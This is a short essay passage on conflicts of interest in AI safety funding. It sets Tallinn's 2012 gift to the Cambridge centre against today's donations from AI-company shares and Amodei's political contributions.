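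Berger's figure is a projection for all American giving, so only part of it would go to AI safety. It is still 32 times the $1.25 billion that six grant-makers close to effective altruism gave in 2025, by Pirate Wires' count. Pirate Wires (2026) separately estimates that the listings could turn well over $100 billion of pledged shares into money that donors can give away. Many of the shares' owners seem worried about their own companies. More than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees had signed a statement in July urging the White House to slow both companies down.

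Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. Suppose a research centre gets £1 million a year from someone who gives away a fixed percentage of a fortune in AI shares. If a government followed the centre's advice and the shares fell by half, the centre would lose £500,000 a year. Its researchers would have a reason to hope governments ignored their advice, even if the donor put no pressure on them. But a collapse in DeepMind's value in 2013 would hardly have affected CSER's funding, because Tallinn had money from Skype.

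The same money is also reaching American midterm campaigns, as *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a political group that favours AI safety. In 2012 no head of an AI company was paying for that kind of campaign. Amodei's donation gives people a much better reason to suspect that safety rules are meant to help Anthropic than Tallinn's funding of the Cambridge centre does.

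Official bodies are having to take such ties seriously. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, found that a United Nations panel on AI had close links to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. But this kind of funding doesn't always stop recipients from criticizing AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* includes the Center for AI Safety in its complaint, yet the center's *AI Safety Newsletter* put accusations of recklessness against Anthropic in its headline the week after the company's shares began trading.

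None of this is a reason to judge Tallinn's £60,000 gift in 2012 more harshly, but the same gift would deserve more suspicion today.
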